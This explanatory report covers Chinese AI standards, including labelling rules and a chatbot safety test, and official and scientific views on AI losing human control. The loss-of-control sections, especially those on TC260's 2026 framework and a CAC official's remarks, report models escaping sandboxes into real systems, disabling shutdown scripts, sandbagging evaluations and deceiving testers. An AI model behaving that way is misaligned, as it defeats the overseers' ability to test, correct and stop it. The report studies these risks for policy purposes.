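China's current standards system dates from a standardisation law that took effect in 2018. *Geopolitics of digital standards* (2021) describes five types of standard: national, sector and local standards, which state bodies coordinate, and those issued by industry associations and by individual companies. The Standardization Administration of China (SAC) oversees more than 1,300 technical committees and subcommittees, some of them through ministries.

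A regulator or a committee proposes the subject of a national AI standard. Institutes, universities and companies then supply the drafters, the committee publishes a draft for comment, and SAC issues the final text together with its parent agency, the market regulator. TC260 answers to SAC, but its chair is the CAC, which will also judge companies by the standards the committee writes.

Company experts reportedly do most of the drafting, while state bodies formally lead the work. Companies benefit because they can warn officials about tests that nobody could pass and can learn early what the CAC will want.

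Foreign companies have had less access. A law in force since 2020 obliges the state to let them take part equally, but members of the US-China Business Council reported that two TC260 working groups kept them out. Their applications stayed "in perpetual limbo", although no formal policy excluded them.

The code on the cover of a standard shows its legal status. Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling* explains that "GB" (*guobiao*, or "national standard") marks a mandatory standard and "GB/T" a recommended one. The 2018 reform cut the number of mandatory standards, but officials can still give a recommended standard force by citing it in a regulation or by having public buyers prefer products that meet it.

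Companies must make filings before they launch generative AI. According to Ng, the safety self-assessments in those filings largely followed TC260's voluntary text by 2024.

### Labels on AI-generated content

In August 2023, TC260 issued a draft guide proposing labels at least 20 pixels high, or covering 0.3% of the screen, and gave the public three days to comment, according to Akin Gump's *Technical Committee Issues Practical Guide to Cybersecurity Standards* (2023). The mandatory standard, GB 45438-2025, which the CAC proposed, followed on 28 February 2025. A week later, the CAC and other ministries issued labelling measures. The standard and the measures took effect on 1 September 2025.

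The standard and the measures require two kinds of label. An explicit label is one that people can see or hear, and an implicit label is data inside the file. For a short AI-generated video in ordinary high definition, 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, the process runs as follows:

1. The company whose tool made the video puts text at the edge or corner of the opening frame. The text must mention AI and say that the content is generated or synthetic.
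2. The letters must be at least 5% as high as the frame's shortest side, which here means 54 pixels, and must stay on screen for at least two seconds.
3. The company adds a field called "AIGC" to the file's metadata. It records that the content is AI-generated, the company's name or code, and a unique number for the video.
4. When someone uploads the video, the platform reads the field, puts a prominent notice around the video and adds its own name and number to the file.

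Audio needs a spoken label or a rhythm of short, long, short, short, which is Morse code for "AI".

If a file carries no such data but the uploader says AI made it, the platform must warn viewers that it may be AI-generated. If the uploader says nothing but the platform detects traces of AI, the platform must mark the file as suspected AI-generated content. The metadata field has a separate value for each of these two cases and for files that already carry the data.

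AGORA's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025) shows how the CAC tied the standard to its other powers. Article 11 requires companies to follow mandatory national standards, and Article 12 makes them submit labelling material when they file an algorithm or undergo a safety assessment. Article 9 lets a company leave out the visible label if a user asks, provided that it explains the user's duties and keeps a log for at least six months.

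The measures ban malicious removal of labels, but editing or copying a file can easily erase its metadata. Digital watermarks are harder to remove, but the standard makes them optional. If an uploader deletes the metadata and doesn't disclose that the content is AI-generated, the platform has to rely on its detection software, so the system probably works better on careless users than on people determined to deceive.

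SAC chose a different format from the one that large foreign companies use. According to IPTC's *China and Spain introduce AI generated content labelling requirements*, Meta, Apple and Google identify AI-generated images with a metadata property created by the IPTC, a standards body for the news media. The IPTC calls this property the global standard, though it is describing its own product. Still, a company that sells image tools in China and abroad will have to write both labels. The Chinese format also lets officials trace each file to the company that made it and the platform that spread it.

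### The chatbot test

The generative AI standard, GB/T 45654-2025, is recommended, not mandatory. SAC and the market regulator issued it on 25 April 2025, and it took effect on 1 November. Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) lists 41 drafting organisations, including DeepSeek, MiniMax and several companies that had worked on TC260's 2024 requirements. IBM, Intel and Panasonic, which had helped with the 2018 white paper, are not among them. They may not have been welcome, or may have had little reason to join, since the standard covers services for the Chinese public.

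The standard sorts its 31 risks into five groups. Eight concern violations of "socialist core values", from inciting subversion to spreading pornography, and nine concern discrimination. The rest cover commercial violations, harm to other people's rights, and inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive services such as medical information.

Companies start with the training data. They sample each source before collecting from it, and must leave the source alone if more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy". They sample again after collection. They also keep a library of at least 10,000 forbidden keywords, which they update every week, and a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, which they update every month. The standard then sets these pass marks:

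| What the assessor checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items of each type (text, images and so on) | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, by software | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable |
| The model's answers, by hand and again by software | 1,000 questions each time | 90% free of all 31 risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
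| Questions the model should answer | 300 | Refuses at most 5% |

The last test stops a company from making its chatbot safe by having it refuse to answer. The questions that a general chatbot should answer must cover China's political system, beliefs, image, history and "heroic martyrs". A model therefore has to discuss these subjects without failing the test for subversion and harm to the national image.

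The 90% pass mark is lenient in one respect, because it applies to the average across all the risks. The question bank needs only 50 questions on each political or discrimination risk, so a random sample of 1,000 from a bank of 2,000 might contain about 25 on inciting subversion. A model could fail all 25 and still score 97.5% if it answered everything else well. The refusal test has a similar gap. CAC officials would be very unlikely to approve a model with such failures, so their judgement must matter as well as the published pass marks.

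Some of the rules protect users' privacy. Users must be able to stop a company from training on what they type, and the drafters suggest that the setting should take no more than four clicks to reach. But CSET's translators doubted whether officials could enforce the stricter demands while Chinese companies compete so fiercely. CSET had also translated a draft of a companion standard on data annotation, which means tagging examples for a model to learn from. In a note to that translation, *Cybersecurity Technology*, CSET pointed out that the draft's idea of safety includes censoring criticism of Party rule.

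### Chinese proposals at ISO and the ITU

Reliable counts of Chinese influence exist for ISO as a whole, but not for AI alone. *What Washington Gets Wrong About China and Technical Standards* (Sheehan and Feldgoise, 2023) reported that Chinese representatives sat on 465 ISO committees and subcommittees in 2005 and 668 in 2021, which put China third behind the United Kingdom and Germany. China held 69 secretariats in 2021, slightly fewer than in 2016, and ranked sixth. These figures suggest that China participates widely in ISO but does not dominate it. They cover everything from sewing needles to autonomous vehicles and predate the boom in generative AI.

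The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency with 193 member states, has weaker safeguards. Participants told Sheehan and Feldgoise that geopolitics could drive decisions in its standards arm, and that Chinese companies submitted dozens of poor proposals because the Chinese government pays a subsidy for each one. Some American companies left as a result. *Geopolitics of digital standards* reports that others had gradually left earlier for reasons unrelated to China, such as the privatisation of telecoms and the appeal of faster private consortia. These departures give the remaining participants more influence.

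In December 2019 the *Financial Times* reported on leaked ITU documents in which ZTE, the camera maker Dahua and the state-owned China Telecom proposed standards for facial recognition and video monitoring. According to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese tech companies are shaping UN facial recognition standards*, the draft would have required systems to store people's facial features, including race, skin colour, birthmarks and scars, in a database. Suggested uses included police checks on people in public places, checking attendance at work, and checking the local population against a list of fugitives. Human rights lawyers objected that the drafters had gone beyond technical specifications and into policy.

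The companies partly wanted interoperability, so that surveillance equipment from different makers could work together. Axios' *China's move on face-recognition standards* (2019) acknowledged that the standards would allow this, but also noted that the same industry had grown by watching and repressing the Uyghur minority. The lawyers still had the stronger argument, because cameras and databases from different companies can exchange images without recording anyone's race. Interoperability alone therefore cannot justify a requirement to store it.

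At about the same time, the Chinese government announced a domestic working group on facial recognition standards, led by SenseTime, with Tencent and Alibaba among its members. According to Fortune (2019), these standards might spread abroad through the companies' products even if no international body adopted them.

### State power or market access?

Some American analysts see all this as the Chinese state taking over international bodies. *Countering China's Growing Influence at the International Telecommunication Union*, from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative Washington think tank, argues that failure to protect the ITU's independence would affect every American, with consequences for safe air travel and the work of the armed forces. Supporters of this view can cite the white paper's talk of dominance, the subsidies, and a 2021 *Wall Street Journal* report that Chinese participants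 at two telecoms meetings had been told to vote for Huawei's proposal.

That report is the best evidence for the state-power view. Companies everywhere vote for standards that suit their own products. If companies often voted for a rival's proposal because their government wanted them to, it would be hard to explain that as a search for customers.

Undue Chinese influence over technical standards does not seem to be common. Sheehan and Feldgoise read 15 submissions from American private-sector organisations, mostly industry associations, to a US government inquiry on the subject. One described a case of undue influence, and two more mentioned the concern. The researchers acknowledged that companies may have kept quiet for fear of losing business in China, but standards professionals told them much the same in private. They also reported that the recommendations of China Standards 2035, a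 project many in Washington took for a master plan, set off infighting in the Chinese bureaucracy and were never fully adopted.

Sheehan and Feldgoise also argued that a bad standard does little damage, because most international standards are voluntary and the industry can ignore them. This is convincing for products such as mobile phones, where large companies have their own engineers to judge a proposal, but less so for surveillance cameras in a country without that expertise. According to the *Financial Times* report, governments in Africa, the Middle East and Asia more often adopt ITU standards as policy, partly because some lack the resources to write their own. The same regions buy a good deal of Chinese surveillance equipment. However, there are few documented cases of Chinese companies using standards to lock a country into their technology, and these mostly involve railways.

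The ITU can also help the Chinese government protect its market. World Trade Organization rules require members to use international standards where they exist, so that they can't invent domestic ones to keep foreign companies out. Chinese officials could get the ITU to adopt a domestic standard and then enforce it at home as an international one.

On this evidence, commercial motives explain most of what Chinese companies do in these bodies, and the state explains the subsidies and the occasional bloc vote. *Corporations and the Making of Public Standards in International Law* points out that Western governments objected on human rights grounds in the facial recognition dispute, but that the power of corporations to write public standards was also at stake. That concern would also apply to an American camera maker with the same access.

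### Frontier risks in the plans for 2025 and 2026

The final generative AI standard lists 31 risks, but loss of control is not one of them. TC260 had already planned to cover it in other standards. In January 2025, four months after publishing its AI Safety Governance Framework, TC260 released a draft map of 24 current and future standards. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), the draft includes plans for standards on loss of control, alignment (making a model's behaviour match what people intend), risk assessment and AI agents. One proposal was a guide to building "guardrails" against loss of control, though Concordia AI could not tell whether anyone was working on it.

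The industry ministry has a separate committee, founded in December 2024. On 27 March 2025 it published a draft plan that covers interpretability (finding out how a model reaches its answers), risk classification and the safety of agents. The committee wanted to finish in two to three years, or between early 2027 and early 2028. Its standards would rank below national ones.

Concordia AI called the short deadlines a promising signal, and outsiders can at least check whether they are met. TC260 has begun to deal with agents, drafting its guide to OpenClaw in 2026, but advice on configuring one existing program is very different from a test of whether a model would evade human control.

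Such a test would need a separate pass mark for loss of control. If TC260 simply added loss of control to the chatbot standard, GB/T 45654, as a 32nd risk with the usual minimum of 20 questions, those questions would make up 1% of a 2,000-question bank, and a model could fail all of them and still pass. The test would also need to check what an agent does when given tools and a task, because the current questions measure only what a model writes.

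## What has the Chinese government said about losing control of advanced AI?

Chinese officials and their advisers wrote about the risks of future AI several years before TC260 planned any standards on loss of control. Higher-ranking people now discuss the subject in more specific terms, but no binding Chinese rule yet sets the point at which a model is too dangerous to build or release.

### From the 2019 principles to the Politburo

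In June 2019 an expert committee under the science ministry published eight non-binding governance principles for AI. In one, *anquan kekong* ("safe and controllable"), the committee asked for AI systems that people can audit, supervise and trace. In another, it called for continuing research into the potential risks of "more advanced" AI, but did not name those risks. The same committee wrote the 2021 ethical norm on human control.

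At the Third Plenum in July 2024, the Party's leaders called for oversight of AI safety and linked it to national security. Six months later at Davos, Ding Xuexiang, the executive vice premier and China's top official for science and technology, called unchecked international competition over AI a "gray rhino", meaning a very likely danger that people neglect. He said that China would not compete recklessly, and compared safety to the brakes that let a driver accelerate with confidence. Concordia AI noted that officials rarely call a specific risk a gray rhino, and that when they had used the term in finance, the government also took concrete action. But Ding was warning about competition between countries, for which Beijing mostly blames Washington, so the speech did not commit Chinese developers to anything.

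In February 2025 the government added AI to the risks that officials must monitor under the National Emergency Response Plan, alongside animal epidemics and financial anomalies. Three days later the Politburo, the Party's top 24 officials, held a study session on public safety that grouped AI with disaster prevention and food safety. A second session, on 25 April, dealt only with AI. Xi spoke mostly about chips, software and practical applications, but he also asked for systems of technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response to keep AI "safe, reliable and controllable". In 2026 TC260 repeated his list of three systems almost word for word under a principle on preventing loss of control.

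In September 2025, TC260 also issued a guide to AI emergencies that sorts incidents by type and seriousness. According to AI Safety in China, the guide does not explicitly address frontier risks, meaning those from the most capable models.

### What officials said in 2026

In May 2026 the CAC, the economic planning commission and the industry ministry listed "operational loss of control" among the security risks of AI agents. Under their policy, developers must get better at noticing, stopping and recovering from improper behaviour by an agent, and users should keep the final decision, according to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a Reuters report in The Standard.

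The Chinese term for loss of control, *shikong* (失控), is broader than its English translation suggests. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) found no established definition of it for AI in Chinese writing. In general use, it can mean that a machine no longer works as people intend or that people can no longer manage it. An AI agent that deletes the wrong folder could fit the first meaning, so an official who mentions *shikong* isn't necessarily talking about superintelligence.

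Wang Lihong, deputy head of the CAC's Cybersecurity Coordination Bureau, was more specific at a press conference on 1 September. Wang said that incidents at several large technology companies had shown the risk of advanced models losing control. Some models had bypassed their sandboxes, the sealed environments in which companies test them, and broken into real systems. Wang was probably referring mainly to an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models.

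Global Times' *Top cyber regulator warns AI risks including algorithms opacity, OpenClaw-like agent hijack* reported this as one of five challenges on Wang's list. The last was "technological hegemony", which Wang said included American export controls and misleading foreign tests of Chinese models.

Wang also said that AI had made it easier to enter ethically risky fields such as biology and genetics, which could lead to more breaches of research ethics. *AI Safety in China* described this more broadly in its next headline, which said that the regulator had flagged "AIxBio risks". The breaches could include engineering a pathogen, but also unauthorised gene editing, and Wang did not mention weapons. The government has been clearer about chemistry. Its arms control white paper of November 2025 called the risks from combining AI with dual-use chemicals increasingly prominent, as *AI Safety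 in China #24* reported, but did not mention AI in its sections on nuclear and biological weapons.

Xi himself told the Shanghai conference in July 2026 that AI should "always remain under human control", according to NDTV's *Explained*.

In September the heads of several American AI companies called for slower development of the most capable models. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, responded on 14 September that "fearmongering" and confrontation would only disrupt global governance (CNA, *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*). The next day he urged governments to strengthen safeguards promptly to keep AI from getting "out of control" (ETV Bharat, *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings*, 2026).

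Guo accepted the risk but rejected the American remedy, and the two positions are consistent. Kendra Schaefer, a technology policy analyst, gave a similar explanation in Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*. She said Beijing takes AI risk seriously but does not accept that Chinese progress is the problem. This seems to describe what officials say accurately, but they still have no answer to what Chinese developers should do if their own progress becomes part of the problem.

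### Three editions of one framework

The longest official treatment of loss of control is TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework, which the committee has published each September since 2024 under the CAC's guidance. According to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), research institutes and companies helped write the third edition. The framework is advice from a standards committee, not a government order, although news reports often attribute it to "the Chinese government" or "the CAC".

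| | 1.0 (September 2024) | 2.0 (September 2025) | 3.0 (September 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Future AI might acquire resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for control | These dangers might follow a sudden "leap" in intelligence | AI already shows signs of improving itself, and some current models have resisted shutdown or escaped from tests |
| Main measures | Value alignment, emergency response and grading of AI systems | Five levels of risk, principles for trustworthy AI and a new principle of "preventing loss of control" | Monitoring, early warning, supervised trials of new technology, and limits on what agents may do |
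| Addressed to | Governments, companies, institutes and individuals, but mainly companies | Developers, service providers and users | Separate guidance for developers, deployers, operators and users |
| Binding? | No | No | No, but regulators may judge companies by it |

In 2024 TC260 said only that a struggle for control could not be ruled out. An expert interpretation of the second edition, published on the CAC's website, went further, mentioning risks to human survival and the possibility of "AI breaking loose".

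In the preface to its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), TC260 wrote that AI "has already shown" (已显现) signs of accelerating its own progress. It left open "whether" (会否) the speed and direction of that progress would go beyond what people can foresee and control, and asked only for attention and vigilance. The Korea Times' *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026) summarised the preface less carefully, as a warning about a self-accelerating trend that could exceed human control.

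TC260 still treats escape from human control as a possible effect of AI on society, but it is firmer about existing models, listing "behaviour that departs from expectations" among their technical faults. A model with this fault may take permissions or resources without authorisation, deceive its testers, hide what it can do or refuse instructions.

A text box gives examples from industry reports. One model disabled a shutdown script to finish its task. Another recognised that it was being tested and performed worse to get a better evaluation. Others broke out of isolation and into real systems to raise their test scores. These examples matter because regulators can test for such behaviour, whereas nobody knows how to test whether a future AI will want to compete with humanity.

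An appendix sets rules for managing agents. Under these rules, a company should give each agent its own identity and only the access its work requires, have a person approve risky actions, and cancel the agent's credentials when it retires the agent. *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a commentary in the South Korean outlet OhmyNews, compared the rules to personnel management. They are sensible controls for an agent that makes mistakes or is taken over by an attacker. They would help less against the deceptive models in the text box, because a person who approves an action has to understand what the agent is really doing.

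TC260 wrote that promoting innovation is the "first priority" (第一要务) and asked officials to tolerate mistakes in new technology. Under the same principle, it told them to act promptly on risks to human survival, and elsewhere it called for research into shared norms on catastrophic risks. It also counted export controls by "individual countries" as a safety risk inherent in AI, because such controls can cut off the supply of chips and software. The term *anquan*, which means both safety and security, covers this concern as well as catastrophic risks, though an American reader would probably call the export controls a trade dispute.

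The third edition is guidance, as Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, said in an interview with state television. China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) reports that Wen called it a "benchmark" that regulators may follow. In the Chinese version, CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), Wen compared it to a ruler (尺子) that regulators can use to measure companies. This comparison is a little closer to enforcement than the English suggests, and regulators already use TC260's chatbot requirements this way.

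The Carnegie Endowment expected the second edition to preview future standards and possibly regulations. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argued that the CAC has chosen to keep its influence through these yearly updates rather than by issuing more binding rules.

### Why CAICT ranked loss of control below data leaks

In November 2025 CAICT published a 58-page report on AI safety. ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)* lists the affiliations of the report's four authors, which include the industry and police ministries. The report describes "frontier risks" that come from the model itself, such as resistance to alignment and the development of self-awareness. It cites AI agents that talked to each other in a non-human language as an example of self-awareness, but this is weak evidence, since two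 programs can exchange code without being self-aware.

CAICT suggested deciding which AI risks to deal with first by considering how severe the harm would be, how likely it is, and how mature the technology behind it is. Harms that are serious, likely and already caused by current systems get high priority. Data leaks by some industries' chatbots get medium priority, because they are common but do fairly little damage. Loss of control of AGI gets medium-to-low priority. CAICT rated its severity as very high, but thought it unlikely in the near term and the technology immature. Applications still at the proof-of-concept stage may get low priority.

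CAICT evidently gave severity less weight than likelihood and maturity in this ordering. If it had multiplied the size of each harm by its probability, the order might have been different. Suppose a data leak is certain this year, and an AI disaster would be a million times worse but has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening. The disaster's expected harm is still 1,000 times the leak's.

The ranking makes more sense as a list of what to regulate first. Officials can already write a test for leaks, but a detailed rule for AGI might be useless by the time AGI exists. CAICT also called for long-term monitoring and technical preparation. But the ranking raises the priority of a danger only as it becomes likely, and a government may need years to prepare for a disaster it cannot reverse.

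CAICT's test results suggest that it has put more effort into misuse and hallucination than into loss of control. In the same report, it published tests of 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.AI. People without expertise got working attack code from them in 32.7% of attempts. When CAICT started its general safety benchmark in April 2024, the topics included "appeal for power" and "inclination for anti-humanity". But the update for the first quarter of 2025 reported results only on hallucination, the tendency of models to make things up.

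CAICT made its ranking before the incidents of 2026. The third framework gives examples of models disabling shutdown scripts or escaping from tests. These are serious and have already happened, so under CAICT's method they should rank well above medium-to-low, even if AGI's ranking does not change.

### What the draft AI laws would change

Two groups of legal scholars have written draft AI laws that would impose stricter requirements on developers. The draft from a group led by Zhou Hui, of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, would put the riskiest kinds of AI on a "negative list" and require a permit to develop or offer them. The draft from Zhang Linghan's group would create a category of "critical AI", which includes models above a certain scale, and require developers of such AI to carry out regular safety assessments. Both drafts would leave regulators to decide which AI systems belong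 in these categories.

Zhou has since proposed a stronger measure in a journal article, a legal "safety valve" that would let the State Council temporarily suspend the development or deployment of specific high-risk AI, under strict conditions to prevent abuse. He cited leading scientists who warn that misaligned superintelligence could threaten human survival. But he wanted the safety valve to follow a general AI law, which China does not have, and he admitted that Chinese legal scholars disagree about whether the country needs such a law now.

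China's legislature has not hurried to pass an AI law. In March 2025 its Standing Committee promised only to "strengthen legislative research" on AI, and AI Safety in China found no urgency in that year's legislative plans either. Lawmakers instead amended the Cybersecurity Law to add a clause on AI, which created no new duties for developers. In August 2026 Sun Xiaobo, the foreign ministry's senior official for AI, told a UN meeting that China was speeding up its research into broader AI legislation. That is a slightly stronger promise than the one in 2025, but Sun's ministry does not write domestic AI law.

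### Is the state racing to build superintelligence?

Some observers think Beijing's goal is to put AI to work across the economy, not to reach superintelligence as soon as possible. Wanting superintelligence quickly would give officials a reason to keep limits on developers weak. Reuters reported that the government has pushed since early 2026 to integrate AI into all industries as a new source of growth. The State Council's "AI+" policy of August 2025 has the same aim, and the targets in the 2017 plan concern industry and scientific leadership, not superintelligence. Officials generally treat AI as a powerful technology that they can govern through standards and oversight.

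Others believe that China is racing. Dario Amodei, head of the American company Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that "CCP-associated projects" would pull ahead if American companies slowed down by more than their lead. Supporters of this view can point to an April 2023 meeting at which the Politburo told officials to attach importance to developing *tongyong* AI (通用人工智能). According to Ng, six provincial-level governments, including Beijing, Shanghai and Guangdong, had issued policies on AGI or large models by 2024, mainly to promote development. The state also backs laboratories such as the Beijing Academy of AI.

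An essay from the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a Beijing institute linked to the security services, listed developing AI more slowly than other countries as one of the risks to national security.

The evidence for a race depends partly on the translation of *tongyong*, which means "general" or "general-purpose". The Politburo may have meant AI that matches humans at most tasks, or large models that can do many jobs. The local policies are ambiguous in the same way, since a city that subsidises computing power for large models is supporting both. The 2023 statement shows that the leadership wanted more capable general models, but not that it had superintelligence in mind.

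Zilan Qian, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, questioned other common signs of a race. Her *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* argued that American observers often mistake Chinese ambitions for achievements and resources for useful capabilities, while benchmarks keep showing Chinese models months behind. Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, also wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to run into the risks that American companies were debating, and said developers "may need to speed up" to feel them. But a country can be behind and still be racing, so the gap is weak evidence of what the government wants.

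The first reading fits central policy better. The government has published detailed plans to spread AI through the economy and no comparable plan to build superintelligence. But the evidence doesn't support the stronger claim that the state has decided against superintelligence or would stop a Chinese company from trying to build it. A central plan that reserved large amounts of computing power for AGI research, or a state budget with a target date, would be good evidence of a race.

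### What an enforceable limit would need

The Chinese authorities can hold back AI when they want to. In 2023 companies delayed their chatbots for months while the CAC finished its rules, and released several major products only after the rules took effect. Developers had to satisfy a regulator before releasing a product to the public, and could lose a great deal of business if they went ahead anyway. Official statements on human control impose no similar requirements. They don't identify a dangerous capability, require a test for it or specify what a developer must do if a model fails.

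The current checks also come too late for this danger. The generative AI rules exempt organisations that develop models without offering them to the public. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation. If a model in a Chinese laboratory did the same before its launch, it could do the damage before the company had filed anything with the CAC. The permit in Zhou's draft law would also cover development, so it is more relevant to loss of control than another question in the chatbot test.

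A mandatory standard for agent safety may come sooner. China has begun drafting one, which Concordia AI's Brian Tse said would be the first in the world. *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes a 90-page TC260 report on agents. The report deals mostly with data leaks, unauthorised use of tools and failures that spread between systems, but it also proposes limits on an agent's autonomy and ways for people to intervene. If the drafters make those measures compulsory, regulators could reject an agent that ignores an order to stop. The standard would do more to prevent loss of control if it also applied to agents that companies are still testing.

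## Where do Chinese scientists stand on superintelligence?

Some of China's best-known computer scientists have asked for stricter limits on AI than any Chinese official has proposed. In October 2025 two of them signed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely. Other experts want red lines, better institutions or more safety research, and one prominent researcher thinks most of the industry is taking the wrong technical approach to general intelligence. They all speak for themselves, although several also advise the government.

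### Three scientists who warn of extinction

Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University is China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's most prestigious prize. He told the Shanghai AI conference in July 2024 that people had found a way to create a new species many times more powerful than themselves. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety*, quote him as concluding that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated." Yao thought the destruction could come from the nature of the computer itself or from malicious people.

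In June 2025 Yao warned more specifically that large models will deceive people once they are intelligent enough. If he is right, safety tests become less useful as models improve, because a deceptive model can behave well until the test is over. Yao has more influence than most professors. Xi has sent him a public letter of praise, and graduates of his undergraduate programme have gone on to some of China's leading AI start-ups.

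Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of Baidu, founded Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research. In 2023 he, Yao and two Western scientists, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, started the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), meetings at which Chinese and Western scientists issue joint statements. At the first meeting, he called it crucial for governments and companies to "invest heavily" in safety research, according to CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023). The documents he has signed go much further and include a warning of extinction and the call for a prohibition.

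Zeng Yi, who studies brain-inspired AI at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, told the UN Security Council in July 2023 that AI carries a risk of human extinction in both the short and the long term. In the short term, he said, people have no protection against AI that exploits human weaknesses, and the AI doesn't understand life or death. In the long term, nobody has given a superintelligence any practical reason to protect humankind, and finding one may take decades. The text of his speech is in the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance's *AI for the good of international peace and security* (2023).

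According to a United Nations summary, Zeng also thought that current AI systems process information without real understanding, so people cannot trust them to help make decisions. This is consistent with his warning, since a system can do great harm without understanding anything.

Zeng offered the Council an unusual remedy, saying that people may need to change how they treat each other, other species and the environment. A comparison he made in 2024 probably explains why. He said a superintelligence may see humans as humans see ants. If it learned from how people treat weaker creatures, it would have little reason to be kind to humans. But Zeng did not explain why a superintelligence would copy people if they behaved better.

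Zeng spoke as an expert briefer, not for China. The meeting record, the UN Security Council's *Artificial intelligence*, shows that the Council invited him in that role, together with Jack Clark of the American company Anthropic. China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, gave the government's view at the same meeting. He wanted people to be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". MIRI's quotations from his speech do not mention extinction.

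### Zhou Bowen and Xue Lan

Zhou Bowen directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute that builds large models and studies their safety. He and three colleagues, Yang Chao, Lu Chaochao and Wang Yingchun, set out his approach in *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024). They argue that AI's safety and capability should grow together, following the diagonal on a graph of safety against capability. In their view, most current AI falls below this line, with too little safety for its capability. They also propose a "red line" for catastrophic danger and a "yellow line" that gives early warning of it.

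The diagonal is a useful way to argue for more safety research, but a regulator could not enforce it. Capability and safety have no common unit, so nobody can measure the angle. The rule also implies that capability work has to pause if safety research stalls, which Zhou's collaborators in industry might not welcome.

Xue Lan, a public policy scholar, heads Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance and advises the State Council. He chaired the expert committee that wrote the 2021 norm on human control. He co-wrote a 2024 article in *Science* that warned of an irreversible loss of human control, but he usually talks about institutions.

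In late April 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders invited Xue and Zeng to a public panel on existential risk at the US Capitol. Zeng said there was no practical way to make superintelligence safe enough. Xue said international efforts to address the threat were too fragmented. According to Tsinghua I-AIIG's *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address Global Challenges* (2026), he gave three reasons: people cannot see the risks clearly, technology changes faster than governance, and geopolitics keeps the major AI countries apart. He wanted China and the United States to work together on safety standards, safety technology and emergency protocols.

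Xue also defended what he calls agile governance, in which regulators act quickly, accept some gaps and fix them later, and avoid heavy punishment when a nudge might work, except where there is a clear danger to the public. This has worked fairly well for chatbots and deepfakes, because a bad rule there does limited damage before officials correct it. It is harder to apply to the irreversible loss of control described in the *Science* article, because officials may not get a chance to fix the gap. Xue's exception for clear dangers helps only if officials recognise the danger in time, and his first reason was that people cannot see the risks clearly.

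### Sceptics

Zhu Songchun, who directs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, has long criticised the way most companies build AI. He calls their method "big data for small tasks" and wants "small data for big tasks". In a 2017 essay he compared a parrot with a crow. A parrot can repeat human speech after many examples without knowing what it means. A crow can learn, from very little experience, to drop a nut where cars will crack it and to fetch it when the traffic stops. Zhu thinks AI needs the crow's grasp of cause and effect, and that more data will not provide it.

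If Zhu is right, large language models may never become superintelligent, and forecasts based on their rapid progress are unreliable. But he still supports building AGI. In March 2023, as a member of China's national political advisory body, he proposed giving it the status that the nuclear weapons and satellite programmes had under Mao. The kind of AI he wants would also be harder to control than a language model, because it would have aims of its own. Zhu proposes giving machines human-like values, which many of the scientists who fear human extinction also want to do but don't yet know how.

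Other sceptics accept that the danger is real but think it is a long way off. They include the CAICT researchers who ranked loss of control of AGI below data leaks, and Huawei's Eric Xu, who doubted that Chinese AI was advanced enough to face the risks that worry American companies. Progress in 2026 has weakened the argument that the danger is distant. It has done less to weaken Zhu's argument, which is about how a system learns rather than how well it scores on tests.

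### What the joint statements asked for

Most of the evidence about what Chinese scientists want comes from statements they signed with foreigners. *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists the signatories from the first four IDAIS meetings, and the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* lists those who signed the 2023 extinction warning. The table names only some of the Chinese signatories.

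| Date | Statement | Main request | Chinese signatories include |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | Beijing AI Principles | Research on the risks of AGI and superintelligence; no malicious AI race | Institutions, including the Beijing Academy of AI, Peking University and Tsinghua |
| May 2023 | Statement on AI Risk | Treat extinction from AI as a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war | Zhang Ya-Qin, Zeng Yi, Zhan Xianyuan, staff of SenseTime and ByteDance |
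| October 2023 | IDAIS, Ditchley | Registration, audits, red lines, a third of AI research spending on safety | Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Zeng, Zhang HongJiang |
| March 2024 | IDAIS, Beijing | A list of specific red lines | Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Zeng, Xue, Fu Ying, Huang Tiejun, Zhang Peng of Zhipu AI |
| September 2024 | IDAIS, Venice | Emergency agreements, proof of safety from developers, research on verification | Yao, Zeng, Xue, Fu Ying, Tang Jie of Zhipu AI |
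| July 2025 | IDAIS, Shanghai | Red lines that other countries can verify; AI that is safe by design | Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Xue, Fu Ying, Wei Kai of CAICT |
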